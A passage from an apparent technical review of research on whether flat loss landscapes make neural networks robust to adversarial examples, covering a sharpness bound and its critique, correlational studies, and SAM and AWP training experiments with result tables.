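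They call these regions the "Uncanny Valley", and the closed form explains them. The network is least certain at the decision boundary, so κ peaks there. An attack that continues past the boundary reaches inputs where the network is certain again, but of the wrong class. In the 2024 experiments, a single attack step, equivalent to FGSM, often left the image in a sharp region, so researchers using only FGSM could have concluded that adversarial examples lie in sharp regions.

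Adversarial training moves the flat region further from the image without removing it. Walter and colleagues trained versions of WideResNet-28-4 with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. When they attacked with 20 steps at 12/255, the attacks on versions trained with budgets above 5/255 stayed in sharp regions. With 50 steps at 24/255, the attacks reached flat regions again. Their attacks on three seven-billion-parameter language models gave less clear results. On average, sharpness rose and then slowly fell for Vicuna, did so less clearly for Guanaco, and stayed comparatively high for Llama 2.

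A low κ can even be a warning sign. In a preliminary test on WideResNet-28-4, Walter and colleagues separated clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy using only a threshold on κ. A flat loss around an input therefore doesn't show that the network's answer is safe. The threshold probably wouldn't work as a defence, though, since an attacker who knew it could stop near the boundary, where κ passes through ordinary values.

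### Why the protection is local

Walter and colleagues varied flatness without retraining by multiplying the last layer by factors from 0.25 to 50. They then applied a weak attack with an l2 budget of 0.025, a twentieth of the RobustBench budget. The original ResNet-18 still classified 90.33% of test images correctly under this attack. Larger factors made the loss rise less along the path of the attack. With a factor of 50, the loss in their example stayed almost constant at first and then rose abruptly.

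The distance to this take-off point varied between images. Images with a lower initial κ generally had wider flat basins around them, although the relationship was weaker on CIFAR-100. This relationship is the evidence for local robustness. But κ is measured at the clean image and does not give the distance to the decision boundary.

Walter and colleagues estimated that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had basins about 20 times as wide as those of an ordinarily trained one, yet its Hessian trace was higher, at about 1.0 compared with 0.6. They attribute the higher trace mainly to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence. Ranking the two networks by curvature alone would therefore wrongly identify the ordinary one as more robust.

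In the abstract, they also claim that robustness beyond the immediate neighbourhood requires the loss to curve sharply away from the data. None of the paper's numbered results proves this, so their conclusion that flatness gives "local but not global" robustness rests on the bound and the experiments.

A small example, which comes from neither version of the work, illustrates the difference between local and global robustness. A two-class model uses its two input numbers directly as features, so C = 1, and its last layer has rows (10, 0) and (−10, 0). The margin between the two logits is 20 times the first input number, so the decision boundary lies where that number is zero. For the input (0.1, 0.9), with the first class correct, the margin is 2. Multiplying the last layer by 5 increases the squared weight norm 25-fold but shrinks p(1 − p) about 2,313-fold, so κ falls about 92-fold.

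| | Original | Last layer × 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logit margin | 2 | 10 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.881 | 0.99995 |
| κ | 34.4 | 0.37 |
| Distance to the decision boundary | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rise in loss if the attacker moves the input by 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.007 |
| Rise in loss if the attacker moves the input by 0.2 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

Within the boundary, the second model's loss is more stable, as the theory suggests, but beyond it the loss rises five times as much as the first model's. The two models make the same prediction for every input, so they have the same robust accuracy at every budget.

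Rescaling can nevertheless make a real network appear more robust. When Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer of a ResNet-18 by 100, its accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 0% to 93%, equal to its accuracy on clean images. The scaled network was still as vulnerable as before, because adversarial images made for the original network fooled it every time, but PGD no longer had a usable gradient. AutoAttack includes a scale-invariant loss meant to catch this failure.

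### A gradient that does not vanish

Opazo (2026), in the single-author September preprint *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, objects to how Walter and colleagues remove the gradient term in their theorem. They drop this term from their Taylor bound for a single example at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. For the radius that covers a whole dataset, they assume only that training has reached a minimum of the average loss, and then apply the single-example bound to every example. At such a minimum the average gradient is zero, but individual examples can have nonzero gradients that cancel out.

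The single-example version also has a problem. With cross-entropy and nonzero features, the gradient for a single example is never zero at finite weights, because more confidence in the correct class always lowers the loss.

In Opazo's counterexample, the training set contains the input x = 1 three times, twice with label 1 and once with label 0. The model's only feature is x itself, and its last layer has two weights, one per class. The weights (0, log 2) give class 1 a probability of 2/3, which matches the fraction of examples labelled 1 and minimizes the average loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the class 1 logit is −1/3 for each example labelled 1 and +2/3 for the example labelled 0, so the three derivatives sum to zero even though each is nonzero.

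Moving x from 1 to 0.99 for an example labelled 1 raises its loss from log(1 + 2⁻¹) to log(1 + 2⁻⁰·⁹⁹), an increase of 2.32 × 10⁻³. This is more than 210 times the increase of 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ that the published bound allows. The bound omits the gradient term, which accounts for the difference. The slope of the loss with respect to x is about 0.23 in magnitude, and multiplying it by the 0.01 change in x gives the observed rise, to within rounding.

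The error also affects the guaranteed radius. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the published formula gives a radius of about 0.03. The change of 0.01 is well inside that radius, but it raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance. The example therefore refutes the guarantee about the loss, although the model still correctly predicts class 1.

One could object that identical inputs with contradictory labels are artificial, and that a network confident about nearly all its data has only tiny gradients. Opazo therefore measured the missing term in five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using the same 2,048 test images for each (10,240 model-image pairs). For each pair, he moved the last-layer features in the direction that raises the loss fastest, by a fraction Δ of their length, and compared the rise in loss with the curvature term ½Δ²κ.

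| Δ | Pairs where the loss rose more than the curvature term | Median gradient term ÷ curvature term | Median repaired bound ÷ actual rise |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 98.34% | 1.06 | 38.0 |

The gradient term is therefore far from negligible in trained networks. With a tolerance of 0.10, a radius computed from curvature alone was too large for 24.43% of the pairs.

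The test omits the published bound's third-order term, which could be large enough in a real network to make up some of the shortfall. It also changes features directly, and an attacker who can change only the image may not be able to produce the same changes. The proof still fails despite these limits, because for small enough changes a nonzero gradient term always exceeds the second-order and third-order terms.

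The objection also affects how to interpret the scaling experiments. In the two-class model, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p and the curvature to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. Scaling up the last layer makes both small on a correctly classified image. Walter and colleagues may well be right that flatter networks have more stable losses, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of low curvature from the effect of a small gradient, and the gradient matters more very close to the image.

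### Adding the same vector to every row

Opazo's other objection is that κ can change when the network's predictions do not. Suppose we add the same vector v to every row of the last layer. Every logit then changes by the same amount, v·φ(x), which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input. The exact measure that κ approximates also stays the same. But ‖w‖² changes, and a large enough v makes κ as large as we like.

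In the two-class model, adding (10, 0) to both rows turns them into (20, 0) and (0, 0). This doubles both ‖w‖², from 200 to 400, and κ, from 34.4 to 68.9. The new weights follow a standard convention for softmax classifiers, which sets one class's row to zero. Opazo proves that if the rows initially average to zero, this convention doubles κ on average over the choice of class.

The remedy is to subtract the average row from every row before computing κ, which gives the smallest value among all equivalent versions. In five ResNets with weights unchanged after training, the uncentred κ was at most 12% higher than the centred one, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, brought the two values closer. So the shift probably distorts few comparisons between ordinarily trained networks. It also does not by itself make a guarantee false, because inflating κ only loosens an upper bound.

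The distortion is more serious when κ is part of the training objective, as in a 2025 study of generalization by Han and colleagues. Opazo took 45 pairs of models with matching predictions and shifted one model in each pair so that its κ was 100 times as large. After both models were trained for a single step with κ in the objective, their predictions diverged in every pair. In five full ResNets, the largest difference in a predicted probability was at least 0.99. With the centred measure, the image models' predictions stayed equal to within about 10⁻¹³. The 100-fold shift was deliberately extreme, but the test shows that training on the raw measure does more than flatten the classifier.

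### A bound that holds

Opazo also gives a replacement bound. Let g be the gradient of one example's loss with respect to its features, and let D be the largest distance between any two rows of the last layer. For every feature change d,

rise in loss ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖d‖ + (D²/8) · ‖d‖²

The first term is the slope that the earlier proof dropped. The second comes from the fact that the curvature of the loss in any feature direction is the variance of a quantity whose range is at most D, and such a variance cannot exceed D²/4. Adding a common vector to every row changes neither g nor D. The bound holds at any weights, whether or not training has reached a minimum, and it covered all 71,680 feature changes in the ResNet test. Solving it for a tolerance ε gives a safe feature radius of

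2ε / ( ‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²ε/2) )

Dividing this by the Lipschitz constant C gives a safe radius for the input.

The new bound also avoids a separate error in the old one's third-order remainder. The weight change equivalent to the input perturbation has size Δ‖w‖, so the remainder should grow with ‖w‖³, but the derivation bounds it as though the change had size Δ. In the two-class model with the fivefold last layer, moving the input by 0.2 raises the loss by 10. With r = 0.9, the published curvature and third-order terms add up to only 0.011, and restoring the gradient term adds less than 0.001. Including the missing factor raises the bound to about 650, which is valid but too loose to be useful. Scaling the model up further sends both the gradient term and κ to zero while the attacked loss grows without limit, so the problem persists as the model approaches a minimum.

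The repaired bound no longer contains κ. It replaces the curvature at the clean image with the largest curvature the last layer could have at any level of confidence, so the flatness of the loss at the trained weights no longer appears in the guarantee. Confidence still helps by making g small, but if it comes from larger weights, D grows as well.

For the original two-class model, the repaired bound guarantees that the answer will not change within a radius of 0.085, close to the true distance of 0.1. Multiplying the last layer by five leaves the model's answers unchanged and makes κ far lower, but the guaranteed radius falls to 0.024. So the bound can still badly understate robustness, but it does not guarantee a larger radius when a model becomes flat through scaling.

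Walter and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early October 2026. Opazo's objection invalidates their proof that low relative sharpness guarantees a particular radius, but it does not affect their closed form or their attack experiments.

### What compression can alter

Neither paper proves anything about compressed models or tests them. Their formulas apply to a compressed network as they do to any other, with every term measured again after compression. The formulas do not relate these new values to the values before compression, so they cannot be used to predict how much robustness a network will keep.

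The closed form shows how compression could change κ without changing robustness. Pruning the last layer lowers ‖w‖², but it may also shrink the logit margins and make the network less confident. If compression divided every last-layer weight of the two-class model by 5, a margin of 10 would fall to 2 and κ would rise about 92-fold, but the decision boundary would not move. Real pruning removes some weights and keeps others, so it would usually move the boundary too, and κ would reflect both effects.

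Distillation can change confidence more directly, because the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The closed form still applies, since the Hessian of cross-entropy does not depend on the target. A student that copies its teacher will therefore tend to have a high κ if the teacher is uncertain and a low κ if the teacher is very confident, regardless of how robust the student is.

Compressing the earlier layers can change the length of the features. Shorter features reduce κ, but they also make the same absolute movement a larger fraction of the feature length. When r is the length of this image's features, the two effects cancel exactly in the curvature term, C²δ²κ/(2r²), so a drop in κ that comes only from shorter features does not indicate an improvement, even by the original theorem.

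The Lipschitz constant C does not appear in κ. Two pruned networks could have identical last layers and identical features on every clean image, and therefore the same κ, while one magnifies small changes to the image ten times as much as the other. Under the repaired bound, the more sensitive network would have a safe input radius ten times smaller. Ranking compressed models by κ could be informative only if they were similar in both confidence and sensitivity to the input, and readers cannot check either when a study reports κ alone.

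## Correlations between flatness and robustness in full-size networks

A flat loss does not guarantee robustness, but flatness could still correlate with robustness among the networks people train in practice. The main evidence for this comes from Stutz and colleagues, who compared more than 70 adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 in 2021. Models with a flatter robust loss generally had a lower robust loss on test images.

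### More than 70 ways to train one network

All these models were ResNet-18s, which Stutz and colleagues usually trained for 150 epochs (passes through the training set) against seven-step PGD at 8/255. Some models used a different loss, such as TRADES, which penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked versions of an image. Others used extra images with guessed labels, random labels for some training images (label noise), heavier augmentation, stronger weight decay, or a different batch size or activation function. A few used methods designed to find flat minima, including AWP and an optimizer called Entropy-SGD.

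They tested each model on the first 1,000 test images. They measured robust loss using 20-step PGD with ten restarts, and robust error, the share of images the network gets wrong under attack, using AutoAttack. For average-case sharpness, they randomly changed the weights by up to half of each layer's norm.

Average-case sharpness and robust loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 and a Spearman rank correlation of 0.87. Sharpness also increased with robust error. Among selected methods, mean sharpness was 0.40 for those with a robust error below 57%, 0.69 for those between 57% and 60%, and 1.21 for those above 60%.

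Worst-case sharpness gave a weaker Pearson correlation of 0.54. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to the size of the neighbourhood. They give that size as 0.00075 in the main text and 0.003 in the supplement, though the results reported are nearly identical. The advantage of the average-case measure may also depend on using robust loss as the outcome. For the 19 methods in their main table, the rank correlation with robust error works out at 0.72 for both measures.

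### Flatness during robust overfitting

The same relationship appeared within single training runs. The baseline began to overfit shortly after epoch 60, and its robust loss ended at 3.91 on test images and 0.17 on training images. Both sharpness measures and the top Hessian eigenvalue rose with the test loss. Stopping early therefore gave a flatter network with a robust error of 54.6% instead of 62.8%. Early stopping also produced flatter minima in the other models whose robustness it improved.

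The 0.85 correlation partly reflects how badly each model overfitted, because Stutz and colleagues did not stop early by default. With early stopping, the mean error of the least robust group drops from 61.0% to 54.4%, close to the most robust group's 53.6% and below the middle group's 56.0%. Most of the difference in robustness between the groups therefore disappears with early stopping, which many researchers already use.

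They also measured eight early-stopped models from RobustBench. They count these as further support because, as a group, the eight were flatter and more robust than their own models. Within the group, however, the sharper models tended to be more robust. The most robust model, with an error of 40.8%, has the highest average-case sharpness (0.70), while the least robust, with an error of 57.6%, has a sharpness of 0.30. Sharpness has a rank correlation of −0.81 with robust loss and −0.59 with robust error.

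The eight models are a small sample, and they differ in architecture and training method. Among the seven most robust methods that Stutz and colleagues trained themselves, the rank correlation between the flatness measure and robust error is still positive, at about 0.6. Even so, the reversal is a good reason not to use flatness to choose between models that are already well trained.

### Lower robust loss without fewer errors

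Robust loss can fall a lot while robust error barely changes. A network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3. The baseline has a worse robust loss, 3.91, yet still classifies 37.2% of attacked images correctly. Its loss is high because it is extremely confident about many of its wrong answers. Making those answers less confident lowers the loss without correcting them. Stutz and colleagues found that reducing robust loss directly reduced robust error only when the loss was below about 2.3.

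| Training | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Robust loss | Robust error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Extra images with guessed labels | 0.32 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 48.9% |
| Label noise | 0.33 | 0.93 | 1.62 | 56.2% |
| Batch size 8 | 1.55 | 12.27 | about 2.2 | 58.2% |
| SiLU activation | 1.71 | 4.20 | 3.81 | 60.0% |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 2.72 | 2.12 | 61.2% |
| Baseline | 1.21 | 6.48 | 3.91 | 62.8% |
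| Constant learning rate | 0.44 | 0.90 | 1.92 | 62.9% |

The constant learning rate made the network much flatter on both measures and halved its robust loss, but did not change its robust error. Training with batches of eight images instead of 128 made the network sharper on both measures and reduced its robust error by 4.6 percentage points. With 1,000 test images, each robust error has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

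Stutz and colleagues write that the activation functions SiLU, MiSH and GeLU, smooth replacements for ReLU, seem to improve flatness without a clear gain in robustness. In their results, the improvement appears only in worst-case flatness. All three were sharper than the baseline on the average-case measure, with robust errors between 59.8% and 61.1%.

The two measures also gave conflicting results for weight clipping, which caps the size of every weight. Lowering the cap from 0.01 to 0.005 reduced robust error from 59.6% to 56.5% and worst-case sharpness from 7.41 to 4.58, but raised average-case sharpness from 0.26 to 0.41. Stutz and colleagues conclude that a method needs at least one kind of flatness to improve robustness. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a robust network that is not flat on one measure still fits the hypothesis if it is flat on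 the other.

Average-case sharpness of the clean loss had a correlation of only 0.27 with robust loss. Worst-case sharpness of the clean loss rose as the baseline overfitted, but was not clearly related to robustness across models.

Stutz and colleagues also report that the top Hessian eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness, but the values they list are less clear-cut. They give eigenvalues for nine models, not counting rescaled copies of the baseline, and the four most robust have the four lowest eigenvalues. The rank correlation with robust error is 0.58, which could easily be chance with so few models. The largest exception is Entropy-SGD, which had the highest eigenvalue of the nine (5773) even though its average-case sharpness (0.28) was among the lowest they measured. The eigenvalue's sensitivity to rescaling is a stronger reason to distrust it than this small comparison.

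### Confidence and regularization as common causes

Both quantities in the 0.85 correlation come from the robust loss. Sharpness measures only the rise in that loss, so a high starting loss does not automatically make a network sharp, but the network's confidence still affects both quantities.

Suppose a two-class network gets an attacked image wrong by a logit margin of 4, and a weight change increases the margin to 6. The loss rises by 1.98, from 4.02 to 6.00. If we halve all the logits, the loss rises by 0.92, from 2.13 to 3.05. The robust loss and its sharpness have both fallen by about half, but the network still gets the image wrong. Scaling the neighbourhood to each layer's norm does not prevent this, because halving the last layer also halves the weight changes allowed in that layer.

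Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than fully confident in the correct class, may have had much the same effect. Robust loss and average-case sharpness both fell by 46%, but robust error fell by only 1.6 points. The flattest of the eight RobustBench models looks like another case. It misclassifies 14.87% of clean images but has a clean loss of 1.84, so it is usually right but with low confidence. Its sharpness is only 0.08, while its robust error of 45.8% is close to the average for the eight.

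Using robust error as the outcome removes part of this problem, and the rank correlation of 0.72 among the 19 methods suggests that confidence is not the whole explanation. Normalizing the logits before measuring sharpness, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did when studying ordinary generalization, could remove more of it.

Regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, is a second possible common cause. Without weight decay, the network had a robust error of 65.7% and an average-case sharpness of 2.53. Strong weight decay lowered these to 58.1% and 0.51. But weight decay could prevent overfitting and flatten the loss through separate mechanisms.

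Stutz and colleagues observe that the successful methods regularize training by keeping the network from fitting the attacked training images completely. Robust error on the training images was 10.7% for the baseline, 43.1% for AWP, and 43.2% for training with the extra images. Flatness could be a by-product of that incomplete fit.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that regularizing with weight decay, data augmentation or even SAM often led to sharper minima, sometimes together with better generalization, calibration and robustness. They argue that sharpness depends on the function a network has to learn. In their synthetic classification tasks, a tighter decision boundary could increase sharpness even when the model generalized perfectly. Researchers use "robustness" for corrupted images as well as attacked ones,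 so these results are weaker evidence about adversarial attacks than about flatness in general.

### Corrupted images and attacked images

Yoo and Yoon ask whether flatness explains why data augmentation makes networks more robust to corruption, attacks and changes of domain. They reason that augmentation producing many images close to the original keeps the loss low around each training image. They then use a first-order approximation to infer a low-loss region of weights from this low-loss region of inputs.

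The theorem guarantees flatness only in a small region of weights, so the experiments matter more. With the sensitivities measured on CIFAR-100, an augmentation that covered every input change up to a length of 0.5 would guarantee flatness only for weight changes up to about 0.002.

They trained a WideResNet-40-2 in the ordinary way and with each of five augmentations, averaging results over three runs. None of these models used adversarial training. They measured the flatness of the clean loss in three ways, including the average loss after adding random noise to the weights. The attacks were PGD with 20 steps for an l2 budget of 0.5 and seven steps for an l-infinity budget of 8/255, without AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 they found:

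| Training | Loss under weight noise | Clean error | Error on corrupted images | Error under l2 attack | Error under l-infinity attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 1.01 | 9.75% | 30.54% | 77.67% | 98.48% |
| AugMix | 0.52 | 4.40% | 15.24% | 70.68% | 99.57% |
| RandAugment | 0.46 | 4.23% | 19.65% | 76.30% | 99.86% |
| PixMix | 0.37 | 4.25% | 10.57% | 65.24% | 99.46% |
| DeepAugment | 0.71 | 19.08% | 31.92% | 91.07% | 100.00% |
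| StyleAug | 1.14 | 9.41% | 30.50% | 91.13% | 99.97% |

The three models with the lowest loss under weight noise also did best on corrupted images, by a wide margin. Accuracy under the l2 attack follows a similar order, but part of the improvement comes from better accuracy on clean images. Dividing accuracy under the l2 attack by clean accuracy gives 24.7% for both ordinary training and RandAugment, although RandAugment cut the loss under weight noise by more than half. The ratio was higher for AugMix (30.7%) and PixMix (36.3%). None of the models resisted the l-infinity attack to any useful degree.

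The results also depended on the flatness measure and the dataset. When flatness was measured by how much random noise could be added to the weights before the loss changed by a set amount, DeepAugment was by far the flattest CIFAR-10 model, yet the l2 attack fooled it on 91% of images. On Tiny ImageNet, PixMix was flatter than ordinary training on all three measures but had a higher l2 error (63.57% vs. 57.89%).

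Yoo and Yoon also combined AugMix with adversarial training based on single-step FGSM. On CIFAR-10, adding AugMix made the network flatter on all three measures and reduced its l2 error from 69.24% to 62.86%, but its l-infinity error rose from 94.55% to 98.40%. An error of 94.55% is very high for an adversarially trained network, so the single-step training had probably produced little robustness even without AugMix.

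The paper concludes that augmentations close to the original image flatten the loss landscape and improve robustness to many kinds of input changes. Its results support this well for corrupted images and partly for l2 attacks, but not for l-infinity attacks.

### Are flatter models always more robust?

Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025), in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, study the link between flatness and robustness in adversarial training spread over several computers, or agents. In centralized training, all agents update one shared model. In decentralized training, each agent trains its own copy on its own share of the data and repeatedly averages its weights with those of its neighbours. The copies differ during training, which may help them escape narrow valleys in the loss landscape.

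Their theory compares how far training tends to climb out of a minimum of the robust loss in n steps. With step size μ and batch size B per agent, the expected rise in robust loss is

centralized: (μ/B) e(n)

decentralized: (μ/B) e(n) + μ² f(n)

where e(n) comes from the randomness of the batches and f(n) from the disagreement between agents. The extra term means that decentralized training leaves sharp minima more quickly and so tends to settle in flatter ones. It matters only when batches are large, because otherwise the first term dominates. The proof also requires an attack budget no larger than the order of μ², so it makes no prediction for strong attacks.

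Cao and colleagues tested decentralized training with WideResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Their main experiments used 16 agents, each processing 128 or 256 images per step. They judged flatness from plots of the robust loss along random weight directions and measured robustness with AutoAttack. Decentralized models were flatter and more robust with an l2 budget of 128/255 or an l-infinity budget of 3/255. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, they still had higher robust accuracy but were not reliably flatter, and were sometimes sharper.

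Cao and colleagues conclude that flatness matters for robustness but is not the only factor, though this depends on the plots being reliable. At 8/255, centralized training with large batches had a noticeably higher training error, and they suggest that this poor fit helps explain its lower robustness.

The flatness measurement is the weak part of this evidence. Stutz and colleagues had already found plots of this kind hard to judge. Their networks trained with small batches or the Adam optimizer were more robust than the baseline but did not look flatter, while AWP looked flat in random directions and very sharp in adversarial ones. The results for weaker attacks also do not show that flatness caused the improvement, because decentralization changes the optimization as well as the flatness.

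### From full-size to compressed networks

None of these correlations involves a compressed model. Stutz and colleagues, Yoo and Yoon, and Cao and colleagues all used convolutional networks, so their results may not extend to transformers. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness poorly predicted even ordinary generalization in transformers.

The correlations are most relevant to whether flatness can rank compressed models by robustness. However, the networks that Stutz and colleagues compared differed largely in how much they overfitted, while compressed versions of a single network differ in which weights they keep or how precisely they store them. A measure that detects overfitting may not detect the loss of a few weights that robustness depends on.

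Whether flatness before compression predicts how much robustness survives depends partly on how much compression changes the weights. If a layer's weights follow a normal distribution, deleting the smallest 73% of them moves the layer by about half its norm, which is the limit of the average-case neighbourhood. Random changes within that limit raised the baseline's robust loss by 1.21, but raised that of the network trained with extra images by only 0.32. This suggests that the second network would tolerate pruning better, but pruning makes one particular change, which could do more or less damage than a random change of the same size.

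Even mild quantization can move the weights well outside the neighbourhood that the worst-case measure covers. If 8-bit rounding spans four standard deviations on either side of zero, it moves normally distributed weights by about 0.009 times the layer's norm. That is 12 times the radius of 0.00075 in the main text and three times the radius of 0.003 in the supplement.

A useful test would start with networks that have equal robust accuracy and similar confidence but different average-case flatness, compress them the same way, and compare their accuracy under AutoAttack.

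## Experiments that flatten the loss during training

Correlations alone cannot show that flatness makes a network robust, so a more direct test is to penalize sharpness during training and see whether robust accuracy rises. The two main methods are sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which flattens the clean loss, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which flattens the robust loss.

### How SAM and AWP work

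Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, look for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. They minimize over w

maximum over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v)

plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Finding the exact maximum at every step would cost too much, so they treat the loss near w as a straight slope. Each training step then has two parts. The first computes the gradient g of the loss on the current batch and moves the weights a distance ρ uphill:

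v = ρ g / ‖g‖

The second computes the gradient again at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones, with learning rate η:

w ← w − η ∇L(w + v)

SAM therefore needs two gradient computations per step instead of one. To compensate, Foret and colleagues trained the networks without SAM for twice as many epochs. SAM still cut a WideResNet's error on ordinary test images from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. All the networks trained on unmodified images.

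Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, apply the same idea to adversarial training. They minimize over w

maximum over v of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(w + v, x + d, y) ]

with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ in each layer l

The limit on v grows with the size of each layer's weights, so it accounts for the rescaling of ReLU layers. SAM's ρ does not account for this rescaling because it is a fixed length for all the weights together.

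Each AWP step changes the images with ten steps of PGD, then moves the weights one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss on those images. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights, uses it for the update, and then undoes the shift. AWP adds only about 8% to the training time, because the PGD attack already takes most of that time.

### What AWP adds to adversarial training

Wu and colleagues added AWP to five kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using WideResNets. They report these robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255:

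| Training | Without AWP | With AWP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART, which puts more weight on misclassified images | 51.10% | 54.23% |
| Pre-training on other data | 54.92% | 57.39% |
| Extra images with guessed labels | 59.53% | 60.05% |

The gains are modest but consistent, and they don't seem to result from testing with a weak attack. For plain adversarial training, the gain was 2.0 points under 20-step PGD and 1.4 points under AutoAttack.

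AWP's advantage over plain adversarial training is larger at the end of a long run than at the best checkpoint. After 200 epochs on a smaller ResNet-18, Wu and colleagues measured 44.4% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with plain adversarial training and 54.7% with AWP. At each run's best checkpoint, the figures were 52.8% and 55.4%. Much of the gap at 200 epochs comes from robust overfitting, which early stopping also prevents.

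Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* and got similar results, with a gain of 9.6 points at the end of training and 3.2 at the best checkpoint. They conclude that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting, but the gain at the best checkpoint still needs explaining. Wu and colleagues also tried weight penalties and two kinds of data augmentation, and none beat early stopping.

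### Flatter networks that were less robust

Wu and colleagues found several cases in which a flatter loss did not bring higher robust accuracy. Such cases would be unexpected if flatness itself produced the gain. Among the methods they first compared, early stopping gave the flattest loss but not the highest robust accuracy. Their explanation is that flatness narrows the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. A network whose training is stopped early has a small gap but has learned less, with about 60% robust accuracy on its training images, compared with about 80% at the end of the run.

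Stronger adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also flattened the loss without always improving robust accuracy. Robust accuracy improved most when γ, the size of the perturbation relative to the weights, was between 0.001 and 0.005. At 0.02 the loss was flatter still, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

Their most informative comparison used random noise in place of the worst-case weight change. Noise as large as the weights flattened the loss about as much as AWP did with γ = 0.005, but it lowered robust accuracy, whereas AWP raised it. Noise up to 0.3 times the size of the weights barely changed flatness or robustness. So two networks can look equally flat but differ considerably in robustness, apparently because one fitted its training data badly.

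The plots show flatness along random directions, so the loss might be flatter in the worst direction with AWP. However, Stutz and colleagues dispute that worst-case flatness is especially important for robustness.

The random-noise result also fits poorly with the paper's theory. Wu and colleagues support AWP with a generalization bound whose flatness term is the average rise in robust error under random weight noise. Training with random noise targets this term directly but didn't help, whereas AWP reduces it indirectly, by reducing the worst case.

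To find out which images AWP needs, Yu and colleagues divided the attacked training images by loss and computed the weight change from one group at a time. Using only low-loss images, which the network already handles well, eliminated robust overfitting. Using only high-loss images did not prevent overfitting and made the network less robust. This suggests that AWP works by stopping the network from memorizing easy attacked images, rather than by making it resistant to weight changes in general.

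They therefore designed a version that perturbs the weights to raise the loss only on low-loss images. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, it reached 62.9% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 58.6% for AWP and 55.5% for plain adversarial training. Under the C&W attack, which targets the gap between logits instead of the cross-entropy loss, the figures were 56.6%, 55.8% and 54.5%. The advantage over AWP shrank from 4.3 points to 0.8, so most of the gain under PGD may reflect a change in confidence that makes cross-entropy attacks less effective.

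### SAM without adversarial training

SAM is in some ways a cleaner test, because no attacked images enter the training. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-18s with and without it and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

| Training | Clean images | l-infinity 1/255 | l-infinity 2/255 | l2 32/255 |
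|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% | 51.7% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial, l2 budget 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% | 84.5% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity budget 8/255 | 84.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% | 80.8% |

Robust accuracy rose with ρ, and SAM did not reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, SAM with ρ = 0.4 raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 13.6% to 28.3% and clean accuracy from 76.9% to 78.7%.

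These budgets are very small. 1/255 is an eighth of the usual l-infinity limit for CIFAR-10, and 32/255 is a quarter of the usual l2 limit. The standard network already classifies 40% of images correctly at 1/255, so a slight increase in the distance to the decision boundary is enough for a large gain. Most of that gain disappears at 2/255.

Wei and colleagues suggest SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters. The third row of the table weakens this suggestion for CIFAR-10, where adversarial training with a tiny l2 budget lost only 0.1 points of clean accuracy and was far more robust than SAM. The case for SAM is stronger on CIFAR-100, where the same adversarial training scored 74.8% on clean images, almost four points below SAM. SAM also needs much less compute, since it doubles the compute of standard training while ten-step adversarial training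 multiplies it roughly tenfold.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, extended the work with AutoAttack, again at an l2 budget of 32/255:

| Dataset | Standard (SGD) | SAM, ρ = 0.4 | Adversarial, l2 budget 128/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.7% | 51.8% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.4% | 25.4% | 57.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2.5% | 10.3% | 32.8% |

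The paper opens with a larger improvement on CIFAR-100, from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the 3.4% is for a network trained with the Adam optimizer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual choice for these networks, already gives 11.4%. The paper also gives two different robust accuracies for SAM with ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another.

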